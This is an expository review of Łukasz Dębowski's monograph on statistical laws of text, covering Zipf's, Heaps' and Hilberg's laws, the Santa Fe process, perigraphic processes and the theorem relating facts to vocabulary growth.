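# Łukasz Dębowski's "Information Theory Meets Power Laws": statistical laws of text and the theory of language models

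## What the book asks, and the laws of text it tries to explain

*Information Theory Meets Power Laws: Stochastic Processes and Language Models* is a mathematical monograph by Łukasz Dębowski of the Institute of Computer Science of the Polish Academy of Sciences. It studies several statistical regularities in long texts, such as how new words keep appearing however far one reads, and the kinds of random process that could produce these regularities. Wiley published the book (xvi + 368 pages) in December 2020, with a 2021 copyright date. The publisher intends it mainly for graduate students of mathematics and specialists in information theory or random processes, and also for researchers in artificial intelligence, computational and quantitative linguistics, and the physics of complex systems.

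The book brings together about twenty years of papers. In the acknowledgments, Dębowski says the work began around 2000, when he left physics for computational linguistics and happened upon a 1990 article by the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg. Hilberg had proposed that the information in a text grows as a power of its length. In much of the book, Dębowski tries to work out what such a law would mean and what else would have to be true of language if it held.

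The book has eleven chapters. The first, "Guiding Ideas", goes through the whole argument informally in about 55 pages. Chapters 2 to 7 take up nearly half the volume and cover the mathematics: probability measures, ergodic theory, entropy, data compression and the theory of computation. From chapter 8 on, the book turns to "more original research", mostly Dębowski's own. Chapter 8 covers power laws for information, chapter 9 covers power laws for repetitions, chapter 10 covers processes that are stationary only on average, and chapter 11 works through toy examples. Every chapter after the first ends with problems, so the book can also serve as a textbook.

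### The question

Dębowski begins by asking what kind of probability distribution suits the utterances of human languages. In Section 1.1, he recasts the question for texts, asking what kind of statistical model could explain how people generate them, including books.

A "language model" here is a probability distribution over strings of symbols. A sensible one for English gives "the cat sat on the mat" a far higher probability than the same words in reverse. The neural network behind a chatbot also defines such a distribution, one token at a time. An engineer builds a particular distribution and measures how well it predicts, whereas Dębowski wants to know what properties the right distribution would have, whether or not anyone can write it down. This question doesn't depend on neural networks. He posed it in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017), one of the papers behind the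 book, while granting that the practical models of the day were far from satisfactory.

In the opening chapter, Dębowski hopes that a better understanding of the power laws might eventually lead to models that score better on the measures engineers use. Engineers have since made enormous progress without the theory. So far it has been more directly useful for explanation. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) uses the statistics of words to derive the power law by which a model's prediction error falls as its training data grow.

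### Entropy, information and complexity

Dębowski idealises text as a stochastic process, an infinite sequence of random symbols. The process is stationary if its probabilities do not depend on position, so the string "the" is as likely to begin at the thousandth character as at the millionth. Two simple stationary processes illustrate the other definitions. In the first, each symbol is 0 or 1, chosen by a separate toss of a fair coin. In the second, an example from Dębowski's *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (2018), a single toss of the coin at the start determines whether the text is all zeros or all ones.

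Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a random quantity X it is H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), which is roughly the average length of the shortest binary encoding of X. The block entropy H(n) is the entropy of the first n symbols of a text. If a separate fair coin toss decides each symbol, H(n) = n. If a single toss decides the whole text, H(n) = 1 for every n, because only two texts are possible and they are equally likely. The entropy rate h is the limit of H(n)/n as n grows, which is 1 bit per symbol in the first case and 0 in the second. It also measures how unpredictable the next symbol remains as a reader sees more and more of the preceding text.

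Mutual information is the number of bits that one stretch of text tells about another. For two adjacent blocks of n symbols in a stationary process it is

I(n) = 2H(n) − H(2n),

the entropy of the two blocks taken separately minus their entropy taken together. With many tosses this is 2n − 2n = 0, since old tosses are no guide to new ones. With one toss it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit: having seen the first block, a reader knows the second. Excess entropy is the limit of I(n) as the blocks grow, that is, the information that the infinite past carries about the infinite future. It is 0 for the first text and 1 bit for the second. Pure noise therefore has a high entropy rate and no excess entropy at all.

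Human writing may not have an entropy in this sense. Dębowski describes stationarity as an idealisation, and in *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* calls a stationary model of all language production "a highly hypothetical entity itself". Entropy is also a property of a distribution, so a single string such as a novel does not have one, although linguists sometimes speak as if it did. *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) therefore uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than a list of the results. Complexity and entropy agree closely on average. If a computer can calculate the probabilities of a process,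 the expected complexity of n symbols exceeds H(n) by at most a constant plus 2 log n. A claim about the growth of entropy therefore has a counterpart about complexity, which can be applied to an actual book.

### Two laws about words

Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word in a text is roughly proportional to k^−α, with α near 1. In the figures for English that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), "the" makes up 7.1% of the words in running text and "of" 3.4%, and the word of rank k has a probability of about 0.1/k. Shannon noticed that this formula cannot hold indefinitely, because the probabilities already add up to 1 at rank 8,727. An unlimited vocabulary requires α to be greater than 1, which the mathematical versions of the law assume.

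Under Heaps' law, which Dębowski's book calls Herdan's law, the number of distinct words in a text of N words grows roughly as N^β, with β below 1. *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English* (Ebeling and Pöschel, 1994) fitted a vocabulary of 22.8·L^0.46 for Grimm's Tales, where L is the length in letters. By that formula, a text twice as long has about 38% more distinct words.

The first law leads to the second, with β = 1/α. A word of rank k has probability proportional to k^−α, so it appears about once in every k^α words. After N words, a reader has probably met the words for which k^α is less than N, or those up to rank N^(1/α), approximately. Some rarer words will also have appeared, and their number is of the same order. If α were 2, a text a hundred times as long would have ten times the vocabulary.

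Dębowski reaches the same result by counting words. Suppose the k-th most common word occurs C·k^−α times. The rarest of the V distinct words has rank V and occurs once, so C = V^α. C is also the count of the most common word. If that word keeps a constant share of the text as the text's length N grows, as "the" roughly does, then V^α is proportional to N, and V is proportional to N^(1/α).

Real texts follow the relation only loosely. Dębowski notes that simple fits to novel-length texts give α of about 1 and β of about 0.8, whereas the relation predicts β = 1. This is partly because the Zipf curve bends, with frequencies dropping faster beyond a rank somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000, and rare words determine how quickly a vocabulary grows.

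Zipf's law alone is weak evidence that a text means anything, because a monkey hitting letters and the space bar at random also produces "words" that obey a version of it. Hilberg's proposal attracted Dębowski partly because it might lead to a law that randomly typed text could not satisfy.

### Hilberg's straight line

The data came from Shannon's 1951 experiment, in which a subject saw the beginning of a passage and guessed the next letter until the guess was right. The passages were 100 samples of fifteen letters each from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and a further test gave the subject 100 letters of context. With no context, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. With 100 letters known, the subject's first guess was right 80 times in 100. From the tallies, Shannon calculated upper and lower bounds on the uncertainty of the next character: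 4.03 and 3.19 bits for the first character, 2.1 and 1.2 for the fifteenth, and 1.3 and 0.6 for the hundredth. Shannon estimated the entropy of literary English at about one bit per letter, and added that structure running over paragraphs and chapters might lower it further.

In 1990 Hilberg redrew Shannon's graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, which turn a power law into a straight line whose slope is the exponent. About a dozen points lay on what Dębowski calls a "straightish line", and from its slope Hilberg inferred that block entropy grows as the square root of length, H(n) ≈ B·√n. He supposed that this holds far beyond 100 characters, even without limit.

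This conclusion rests on few data points. Shannon had no measurements between 15 and 100 characters, so the far end of the line depends on a single test. The exponent of one half is also approximate. If uncertainty per character fell as an exact inverse square root, it would shrink tenfold between the first character and the hundredth, but Shannon's upper bound shrinks about threefold and his lower bound about fivefold. Dębowski now calls the evidence meagre, and later measurements with compression programs gave an exponent closer to 0.8.

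If H(n) = B·√n, then H(n)/n = B/√n, which goes to zero as n grows, so English would have an entropy rate of 0. A reader with a long enough memory could then predict the next letter with certainty. Hilberg accepted this odd consequence of the square-root law. Dębowski finds it unrealistic, though he adds in parentheses, "But we may be wrong."

Physicists interested in complex systems took up Hilberg's article, which had appeared in a telecommunications journal, and loosened the law. Their version adds a linear term:

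H(n) ≈ hn + A·n^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Now h can be positive, which means that every page remains somewhat unpredictable, and the power term describes how slowly the uncertainty per symbol falls toward h. Ebeling and Pöschel wrote the law in this form, apart from a constant, and tested it on *Moby Dick* and Grimm's Tales by counting strings of up to 26 characters. A square root fitted reasonably well. Their test gave little information about h, which they assumed was small and left out of the fit because a single book is too short for most long strings to appear more than once.

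Mutual information gets round the problem of h. Put the relaxed law into the formula for two adjacent blocks, and the linear parts cancel:

I(n) = 2(hn + A·n^β) − (2hn + A·(2n)^β) = (2 − 2^β)·A·n^β.

Suppose that A is 4 bits and β is one half. With h = 0, the entropies of 100 and 200 characters are 40 and 56.6 bits, so the mutual information between two adjacent 100-character blocks is 23.4 bits. With h = 1, the entropies rise to 140 and 256.6 bits, but the mutual information is still 23.4 bits. One can therefore state Hilberg's law without assuming a value for the entropy rate, as the claim that the mutual information between adjacent blocks of length n grows as n^β. The book calls this the relaxed Hilberg hypothesis.

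The cancellation is general. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby base a measure of complexity on it. The part of the entropy that grows in proportion to length doesn't help predict the future, so they measure complexity by the part that remains. They compared three simulated chains of magnetic spins. When the force between neighbours was fixed, the remaining entropy stayed constant. When that force changed from time to time, so that an observer had one number to learn, it grew as the logarithm of the length. When there were forces at many different distances, and a longer sample always gave more of them to learn, it grew as a power of the length. On this reading, there is always more to learn from a text that obeys Hilberg's law.

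No finite-state machine can generate text whose mutual information grows as a power law. A monkey that presses keys independently produces text with zero mutual information. If its keystrokes depend on which of k hidden states it is in, the mutual information is at most log k, or about 10 bits for a thousand states. Power-law growth eventually exceeds any such limit, so the excess entropy is infinite.

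### Four phenomena to reproduce

In chapter 11, Dębowski makes the book's question more specific. He lists four phenomena that natural texts may exhibit, names who proposed each, and asks which toy processes can reproduce them.

| Phenomenon | In symbols | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Positive entropy rate | h > 0 | Shannon (1951) |
| Power-law growth of the mutual information between adjacent blocks | I(n) grows as n^β | Hilberg (1990) |
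| Growth of the longest repetition as a power of the logarithm of length | L(n) grows as (log n)^a, with a > 1 | Dębowski (2012) |
| Power-law decay of the mutual information between two distant symbols | falls as d^−γ at distance d | Lin and Tegmark (2017) |

The longest repetition L(n) is the length of the longest string that occurs at least twice in the first n characters. In "abracadabra" it is 4, for "abra". In a sequence of coin tosses it grows in proportion to log n, so the longest repeat in a million tosses is about twice as long as in a thousand. In German, English and French texts, Dębowski found that it grows roughly as the cube of log n, which makes the factor about eight. People quote, copy and reuse set phrases, so long strings recur far more often than they would by chance.

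Well before Lin and Tegmark, Ebeling and Pöschel measured how much information one letter gives about another some distance away. In the two books they studied, this information fell roughly as the distance to the power −0.37 between 25 and 1,000 letters. The signal is faint at that range, and it fluctuated by 20 to 40% between 100 and 1,000 letters.

Dębowski left Zipf's and Heaps' laws off the list because he restricted it to phenomena that can be stated in purely information-theoretic terms. Laws about words are harder to state that way, because a theory that begins with a stream of characters needs a definition of a word before it can be used to count them. Spaces do not always provide one, since modern Chinese and speech have none between words. Dębowski plans to derive the growth of vocabulary from the growth of information, using a theorem about facts and words. He also needs at least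 one process whose information grows as a power of text length for a reason that makes sense for human writing. His candidate is the Santa Fe process, a text with an unlimited supply of facts to state.

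## Model texts that describe an unlimited store of facts

In the Santa Fe process, every token names a topic and states one fact about it, and the text never contradicts itself. In *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* Dębowski dates the discovery of the process to August 2002. He visited the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico that year.

In the Oxford lecture *Information Theory and Power Laws for Language Models and Stochastic Processes*, Dębowski (2024) pictures the facts as an endless row of cinema chairs, each vacant or occupied. Suppose the fifth thing someone tells a friend on the phone is that the sixth chair is vacant. The fifth topic is then 6, and the sixth fact is "vacant". Dębowski calls the sequence of chairs mentioned the "narration" and the state of the whole row the "knowledge".

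### Building the process

The construction has three steps.

1. Toss a fair coin once for every chair k = 1, 2, 3, … and write down Z_k = 0 if it is vacant or 1 if it is occupied.
2. For each position i in the text, draw a topic K_i, independently of the facts and of all other draws, with P(K_i = k) = k^−α/ζ(α). Here α is greater than 1, and ζ(α) = 1 + 2^−α + 3^−α + … makes the probabilities add up to 1.
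3. Write the token X_i = (K_i, Z_{K_i}), that is, the number of the chair and its state.

The topics follow Zipf's law by assumption. With α = 2, chair 1 accounts for 61% of the tokens and chair 2 for 15%, while chair 100 comes up about once in 16,000 tokens. Each chair has the same state every time the text mentions it, however rarely that happens.

A "fact" in this model is a bit that nobody could work out from the other bits. Most facts in real books are related to one another, so a book may state far fewer facts in this sense than it has sentences. The model's narrator also picks topics without regard to the facts, whereas people tend to mention something because a fact about it is worth mentioning.

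### From topics to Hilberg's law

To record n tokens, one can first write down the topics. This takes n·H(K) bits on average, because the draws are independent. The only thing still unknown is one coin toss for each different topic, since a second mention of a chair adds nothing. If V(n) is the number of distinct topics among n tokens, the block entropy is therefore

H(n) = n·H(K) + E[V(n)],

where E stands for the average. The first term grows in proportion to length, so the entropy rate h is H(K). The second is the growth of a vocabulary whose "words" are topics, and by the argument that leads from Zipf's law to Heaps' law it grows as n^(1/α). This is Hilberg's law in its relaxed form, with β = 1/α.

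A topic of probability p_k has probability (1 − p_k)^n of not appearing in n draws, so the average E[V(n)] is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_k)^n over all k. For long texts, the sum is close to Γ(1 − β)·(n/ζ(α))^β, where Γ is the gamma function. When α = 2, this approximation equals 1.38·√n, and H(K) is 2.36 bits.

| Tokens | Bits needed for the topics | Bits needed for the facts (distinct topics) |
|---|---|---|
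| 10,000 | 23,626 | 138 |
| 20,000 | 47,252 | 195 |
| 1,000,000 | about 2.36 million | 1,382 |

The facts make up 0.6% of the information in the shortest of these texts and 0.06% in the longest. Almost all of the entropy comes from the unpredictable choice of what to mention next, and knowing that choice doesn't help predict anything else.

Two adjacent blocks of 10,000 tokens share 2·138 − 195 = 81 bits. Dębowski (2011) proved in *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks* that the shared information is the sum of (1 − (1 − p_k)^n)² over all topics, which is the average number of topics that both blocks mention. A reader who finishes the first block knows 138 facts and meets 81 of them again in the second. As n grows, the shared information approaches a constant times n^β, which is 0.81·√n when α = 2.

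The process has infinitely many possible tokens, but a real alphabet is finite, so Dębowski spells out each token with the digits 0, 1 and 2. A token that states fact number k becomes k in binary without its leading 1, then the fact as a 0 or 1, then a 2 to mark the end. For example, "The sixth chair is vacant" becomes 1002, because 6 is 110 in binary and "vacant" is written as 0. The shared information still grows as the same power of length, with a smaller constant.

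### Ergodic decomposition

A stationary process is ergodic if the long-run frequency of every string equals its probability. The Santa Fe process is not ergodic. With α = 2, the token "chair 1 is vacant" has a probability of 30%, but in any one text it makes up either 61% of the tokens or none of them, depending on a coin toss made before the text began. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* gives another example, in which the frequencies of "bijection" and "fossil" in a book taken at random from a library depend on whether the book is about mathematics or paleontology.

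By a standard theorem, every stationary process can be decomposed in exactly one way into a mixture of ergodic processes, called its components. A random draw at the start selects the component that governs the entire text. The process that produces all zeros or all ones, depending on a single coin toss, has two components. The Santa Fe process has a continuum of components, one for each possible row of chairs. Dębowski calls a process strongly nonergodic if identifying its component takes infinitely many independent fair bits and a reader can recover each bit from a long enough stretch of text starting anywhere.

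Strong nonergodicity alone does not produce a power law. For example, suppose a coin's bias is chosen at random between 0 and 1, and the coin is then tossed forever. The bias has infinitely many binary digits, and more tosses reveal more of them. But all the information that n tosses provide about later tosses is contained in the number of heads, which has only n + 1 possible values. Two adjacent blocks of 10,000 tosses therefore share at most log₂ 10,001, or about 13, bits of information, and this limit grows only logarithmically with block length. In the Santa Fe process, facts are revealed at a power-law rate because the choice of topics is Zipfian.

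The decomposition also splits the excess entropy into two parts:

excess entropy = information that identifies the component + average excess entropy within a component.

For the text decided by one toss, this sum is 1 + 0 bits. For the Santa Fe process, it is infinity plus zero. The second term is zero because, once the facts z₁, z₂, … are fixed, the tokens are independent draws from a fixed list: (1, z₁) with probability 0.61, (2, z₂) with probability 0.15, and so on. Two blocks of tokens then have zero mutual information.

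### Why the book turns to Kolmogorov complexity

That zero is awkward for a theory of language, because books describe only one world. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* points out that estimating probabilities from frequencies in a single infinite sequence of books almost surely yields an ergodic process. No amount of such data could show that the facts might have been different. In a finite corpus, the choice of books also affects whether a persistent topic appears.

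Shannon's mutual information is zero here because it is calculated from the true probabilities, which in a single component already contain the state of every chair. Neither a reader nor a program that has to print the text is given these states, so Dębowski measures information by Kolmogorov complexity instead. He replaces the coin tosses with a fixed, algorithmically random sequence z₁, z₂, …, which no program can describe much more briefly than by listing it. Almost every sequence of coin tosses has this property. A program that prints n tokens must then contain the equivalent of about one bit for each distinct topic, in addition to what it needs for the narration. If complexity replaces entropy in the formula for mutual information, the result grows as n^(1/α), while the Shannon version stays at zero.

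The definition of a perigraphic process uses a computer program that reads n symbols of text and guesses the bits z₁, z₂, … in order, or answers "don't know". The program's score is the number of bits it gets right before its first error or "don't know". The process is perigraphic if, for some such program and some algorithmically random sequence of bits, the average score grows at least as fast as a positive power of n. This growth only has to hold along some sequence of ever longer texts. The Santa Fe process with fixed facts is ergodic and perigraphic, with exponent 1/α.

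Without the rate requirement, the program would only have to get every bit right eventually, and all stationary processes would satisfy the definition, even plain coin tossing. The bits could be the binary digits of Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. These digits are algorithmically random, but a computer can approximate Ω ever more closely by running more programs for longer. A guesser could ignore what the text says, use its length to decide how long to run the programs, and eventually get each digit right, though not at a power-law rate.

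No computer can calculate the probabilities of a perigraphic process. When a process has computable probabilities, its complexity stays so close to its entropy on average that the number of facts cannot grow as a power of n. If language is perigraphic, any model that runs on a computer can at best approximate it.

### Facts that change

Some facts that texts mention repeatedly, such as mathematical and physical constants, stay fixed. Others, about culture, language or geography, change at various speeds. Dębowski therefore let each chair k switch between vacant and occupied with probability p_k at every step. If every p_k lies strictly between 0 and 1, the process is mixing, which means that later parts of the text become independent of its beginning as the distance between them grows. A mixing process is ergodic, so it has only one component, and any information that two blocks share is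 Shannon information within that component.

The power law still holds if facts change no faster than the text mentions them, that is, if p_k is no larger than the probability of topic k. With α = 2, chair 100 may then change about once in 16,000 tokens, and chair 1,000 about once in 1.6 million. More obscure facts therefore have to last longer, and it is not obvious why they would. If the facts change too fast, the excess entropy may become finite.

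*Multiperiodic Processes* (Dębowski, 2023) gives a simpler version in which a fact can change only when the text mentions it, with a fixed probability p. This process is also mixing. Each distinct topic contributes 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits instead of one. At p = 0.1 this is 0.53 bits, which roughly halves the power law's coefficient without changing its exponent.

### The longest repetition

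The Santa Fe process has a positive entropy rate and obeys Hilberg's law, but it fails the two other tests on Dębowski's list. Once its facts are fixed, the process is memoryless, so its longest repetition grows only as log n, as in coin tosses. In novels, the longest repetition grows roughly as (log n)³.

The evidence for the faster growth comes from 35 texts. When Dębowski shuffled the characters at random, the growth was only logarithmic, according to *Maximal Repetition and Zero Entropy Rate* (2016). The power is uncertain, and Dębowski has estimated it at about 2.5 in one paper and about 3 in another. The estimate also depends on extreme cases, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes, so one long quotation can change the result for a whole book.

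Dębowski (2015) built the random hierarchical association processes in *Regular Hilberg Processes* to reproduce this law. The construction starts with a few symbols and randomly chooses some of the possible pairs to form a pool of two-symbol blocks. It then randomly chooses pairs of those blocks to form a pool of four-symbol blocks, and so on, doubling the length each time. The text consists of one random symbol, then a random block from the two-symbol pool, then one from the four-symbol pool, and so on without end.

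The sizes of the pools control how much the text repeats. If the pool of blocks of length m contains about e^(m^β) members, with β = 1/3, there are about 55 blocks of 64 symbols and about 3,000 blocks of 512. A text of a little over 1.5 million symbols has room for more than 3,000 of the longer blocks, so at least one must occur twice. In as many coin tosses, the longest repetition would typically be about 41 tosses. In general, the longest repetition in a text of n symbols grows as (log n)^(1/β), which is (log n)^3 here.

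The entropy rate is also zero because there are so few blocks. Choosing one of 3,000 blocks takes fewer than 12 bits, or about 0.02 bits for each of the 512 symbols in the block, and the number of bits per symbol keeps falling as the blocks get longer. Dębowski again thinks a zero rate is unrealistic for natural language.

The longest repetition in a text can grow quickly even when the entropy rate is positive. The length of the longest repetition depends mainly on the most likely long strings, whereas the entropy rate depends on typical ones. A language could have some very common set phrases while most of its sentences remained hard to predict. But the book left open the problem of constructing a stationary ergodic process with both fast-growing repetitions and a positive entropy rate. In *Repetition and recurrence times*, Dębowski (2023) sketched a solution, a source that emits sufficiently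 long words independently of one another, and left the full construction for another article.

### Correlations at a distance

Two single tokens of the Santa Fe process share one bit if they name the same topic and nothing otherwise. Their mutual information in bits is therefore the probability that they name the same topic, which is the sum of p_k², or exactly 0.4 for α = 2. This value is the same for neighbouring tokens and for tokens a million places apart, so the process does not follow the law that Lin and Tegmark proposed, which requires mutual information to decay with distance.

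If the facts change, shared information decays with distance. When p_k is proportional to the probability of topic k, the facts that remain unchanged after d tokens are mostly about the rarer topics, those numbered above about d^(1/α), and the shared information falls roughly as d^−(2 − 1/α). For α = 2 this is d^−1.5, a much steeper decay than the d^−0.37 that Ebeling and Pöschel measured between letters.

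Wieczyński and Dębowski (2025), in *Long-Range Dependence in Word Time Series*, doubt that letters are the right units to study, because a word's spelling has little to do with its meaning. They used word embeddings, lists of 100 numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. Their measure, the cosine correlation, is the average similarity of two words a given distance apart, minus the similarity expected if the words were unrelated. They proved that the mutual information between the words, measured in natural-logarithm units, is at least half the square of this correlation. So if the correlation decays slowly with distance, the mutual information cannot decay quickly.

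They applied the measure to as many as 100 books in each of 17 languages from Project Gutenberg. The correlation was visible up to a distance of about 1,000 words. For English, the average fitted values give a correlation of 0.026 between neighbouring words and about 0.003 at 1,000 words, falling roughly as the distance to the power −0.33. A correlation of 0.003 guarantees only a few millionths of a unit of information. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. By eye, it looked like a stretched exponential, which eventually falls faster than any power law, but the power law had the lower average error and its fit converged more reliably.

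Wieczyński and Dębowski found no systematic decay in texts written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA models, and suggested that transformers, the networks behind such models, may lack the necessary memory. The evidence for this is weak because the machine-written texts averaged about 370 to 630 words, too short to show much at a distance of 1,000, and human texts from the same collection gave similarly erratic fits. Wieczyński and Dębowski acknowledge that the texts may be too short for firm conclusions.

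### Word order and kinds of meaning

Shuffling the tokens of a Santa Fe text produces another, equally likely Santa Fe text. Hilberg's law can therefore hold in a text with no grammar, argument or plot. Shuffling the words of a real text, by contrast, destroys its long-range correlations while preserving Zipf's law, as *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) notes.

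An ordered narration can replace the independent draws. In Dębowski's lecture the topics run 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 5, 1, 6 and so on. Topic 1 fills every second place, and once the 1s are deleted, topic 2 fills every third place of what remains. Each later topic follows a similar rule. This narration is entirely predictable, so its entropy rate is zero, and with random facts attached the text obeys Hilberg's law with β = 1/2. Hilberg's law therefore does not depend on a random choice of topics, but Dębowski considers processes of this kind unlikely to be useful models of language.

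In the lecture, Dębowski distinguishes three ways a text can be meaningful. It can describe some knowledge, have a coherent narration, or steer the reader toward a goal. He places the repetition law and the decay of word correlations under coherent narration, where he says the theory is less advanced. He says his results concern only the description of knowledge.

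## Why a text must have at least as many words as facts

Dębowski's main result about the description of knowledge is the theorem about facts and words, in section 8.4 of the book. According to the theorem, a text cannot describe many more independent facts than it has distinct words. Dębowski classes it as an impossibility result in the two-page abstract *There are fewer facts than words*. No stationary source can keep repeating a fast-growing set of independent facts while its vocabulary grows slowly.

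### What the theorem compares

The theorem links three quantities:

growth of facts ≤ growth of shared information ≤ growth of vocabulary.

The facts are the bits that a guesser can correctly infer from n symbols of text before its first failure. The shared information is the mutual information between two adjacent blocks of n symbols. The vocabulary consists of word-like strings that a compression method detects in the text.

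The "growth" of a quantity s(n) means its Hilberg exponent, the upper limit of log s(n)/log n. Both n^0.8 and 500·n^0.8·log n have an exponent of 0.8, and a million times log n has an exponent of 0. So when Dębowski uses the words "roughly less" in stating the theorem, he is comparing powers of text length and ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

The theorem requires the text to come from a stationary process with a finite alphabet. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* proves two versions. The first applies to strongly nonergodic processes. Its facts are coin tosses made before the text began, and it uses Shannon entropy to measure information. The second applies to all stationary processes. Its facts are the bits of an algorithmically random sequence, a computer program guesses them, and Kolmogorov complexity replaces entropy.

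The constants matter for texts of ordinary length. Dębowski (2024), in *Probability for Language Modeling Part III*, worked them out for an alphabet of 27 symbols. If the vocabulary grows as n^0.8, the average number of facts is at most

(13.45·n^0.8 + 19.51)·(log₂ n + 13.84).

For a text of a million characters, the theorem's limit is about 29 million facts. But a million characters from this alphabet can carry only 4.75 million bits, so the theorem adds no further restriction for a book of that length. Its limit becomes the tighter of the two only beyond about 54 billion characters, the length of 54,000 such books.

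### From facts to shared information

Suppose the first half of a text lets a reader work out facts 1 to 1,000, and the second half facts 1 to 800. Both halves determine the first 800 facts. These 800 bits are incompressible, so the halves share at least about 800 bits of information. The exact bound is lower than 800 by a constant plus 4 log₂ 800 (about 39 bits), mostly to account for the bits needed to specify how many facts the halves have in common.

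The general proof compares the first n symbols of the text with the entire infinite continuation. The continuation eventually reveals every fact, so both parts contain any fact that the first n symbols reveal. In the Shannon version, the information the two parts share is H(n) − hn, the block entropy minus n times the entropy rate. The average number of facts revealed by the first n symbols can exceed this only by a logarithmic term.

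An identity then leads back to pairs of blocks:

H(n) − hn = I(n)/2 + I(2n)/4 + I(4n)/8 + …

If I(n) grows as n^β with β below 1, each term is 2^(β−1) times the one before it, so the sum is a constant times n^β. The two sides therefore have the same exponent.

### From shared information to vocabulary

The other half of the proof uses a universal code, a compression method that reaches the entropy rate on every stationary ergodic source. A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the text, so the file's length is at least the text's Kolmogorov complexity minus a constant. Both quantities grow at the rate h per symbol, and after subtracting hn from each, the remainder of the code length is at least as large as that of the complexity, apart from the constant. By the doubling argument above, the saving from compressing two blocks together must then grow at least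 as fast as the information they share. Dębowski still has to show that this saving cannot grow faster than the vocabulary.

His code is PPM, prediction by partial matching. PPM of order k predicts each symbol from the k symbols before it, using the counts so far:

probability = (times this symbol followed this context + 1) / (times the context occurred + D),

where D is the size of the alphabet. If "th" has occurred 100 times and "e" followed it 60 times, an order-2 model with 27 symbols gives "e" a probability of 61/127, or 48%. Longer contexts predict better once the counts are large, but there are more of them to learn. The full PPM code mixes all orders, and the "PPM order" of a text is the one that compresses it best. The PPM words are all the distinct strings of that length in the text. If the order were 2, "abracadabra" would have seven words: ab, br, ra, ac, ca, ad and da. They overlap,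 and they need not resemble the words in a dictionary.

The length of an order-k code has two main parts. The first reflects how unpredictable each symbol is given the final table of counts, and the second is the extra length needed to learn that table along the way. Compressing two blocks together doesn't reduce the first part, because one table never fits two blocks better than separate tables do. The saving comes from learning a shared context once instead of twice. Learning each context adds at most about D·(2 + log n) to the code length, so the total saving is at most the number of PPM words times a logarithmic factor, plus a usually much smaller term for the PPM order.

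Dębowski's earlier proof, in *On the Vocabulary of Grammar-Based Codes and the Logical Consistency of Texts* (2008), which appeared in a journal in 2011, obtained its words from a grammar that generates exactly one text. In the Oxford lecture, Dębowski uses a four-line greeting song as an example:

| Symbol | Stands for |
|---|---|
| A₄ | Good morning |
| A₅ | , (a comma) |
| A₃ | A₄ to |
| A₂ | A₃ you A₅ |
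| A₁ (the whole song) | A₂ A₂ A₄ A₅ dear children A₅ A₃ all. |

The vocabulary is the set of symbols in the left column, here five. The code searches for the grammar with the shortest encoding, so a phrase gets its own symbol only if this saves space. Two texts compressed together can share one grammar, which saves at most a constant times the size of the vocabulary times the length of the longest repetition.

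The grammar version has two drawbacks. First, finding the shortest grammar takes too long for real texts, and faster methods can give misleading results. Dębowski showed in 2011 that for one common family of quickly computed grammars, the vocabulary grows at least as fast as √(n/log n) whenever the entropy rate is positive, even for coin tosses. Second, the proof of the grammar version assumes that the probability of any continuation falls exponentially with its length, which limits repetitions to about log n symbols. Repetitions in novels seem to grow as the cube of log n, so this assumption probably fails for language. The PPM version doesn't need this assumption, and a computer can find the PPM words in almost linear time.

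### Why combining words does not help

Dębowski calls the theorem paradoxical because a modest vocabulary would seem able to state far more facts than it has words. A thousand words, for example, can form a billion three-word sequences. His answer is that texts express repeated facts in fixed phrases. A code that repeatedly finds the phrase "the sixth chair is vacant" treats the whole phrase as a single vocabulary item.

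The theorem counts only facts that a reader could recover from any sufficiently long stretch of the text. An author with a vocabulary of a thousand words could write new sentences forever, each stating a random fact once. Such a text conveys a lot of information, but nothing later in it depends on those facts, so they add to the entropy rate and not to the information that its two halves share. The limit holds even if the text paraphrases the facts, because the proof assumes nothing about how a text expresses them.

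Some listeners objected that facts and words are the same thing, which would make the theorem a tautology. Dębowski replied that words correspond roughly to objects, while facts are true-or-false propositions that usually take several words to state. This answers the objection for dictionary words, but it is less convincing for the theorem's own "words", which can include whole phrases. In the Santa Fe process, for example, each fact has exactly one phrase. Still, the theorem covers all stationary sources, including those where the connection between facts and strings is much harder to see.

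### Letters, words and stationarity on average

Linguists call the division of texts into words, and of words into letters, double articulation. In chapter 10, *AMS Processes*, Dębowski suggests that it arises merely because texts repeatedly describe infinitely many independent facts. With a limited set of letters, a text that reveals facts at a power-law rate needs an ever larger stock of strings. But PPM words all have the same length and overlap, so an increase in their number does not divide a text into units. Grammars do divide it, and in long texts their symbols often match words or set phrases, but that match is observed in real texts and doesn't follow from the theorem.

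A text can be described as a string of letters or as a string of words, and a theory should be able to move between the two descriptions. However, this move can destroy stationarity. Suppose we spell out a Santa Fe text in the digits 0, 1 and 2, beginning with a complete token. The first digit is never 2, because a 2 only marks the end of a token. With α = 2, the second digit is 2 with a probability of 61%, because the token for chair 1 has only two digits. The probabilities of the digits therefore depend on their position, even though the sequence of tokens was stationary.

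The process is still asymptotically mean stationary (AMS), which means that the probability of every event, averaged over more and more starting positions, approaches a limit. These limits define a stationary process, which describes roughly what a reader would see on opening the text at a random place. Dębowski uses this theory, developed in Chapter 10, to turn a process with infinitely many distinct tokens into a stationary one with a finite alphabet, as the theorem requires.

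### Measurements on real texts

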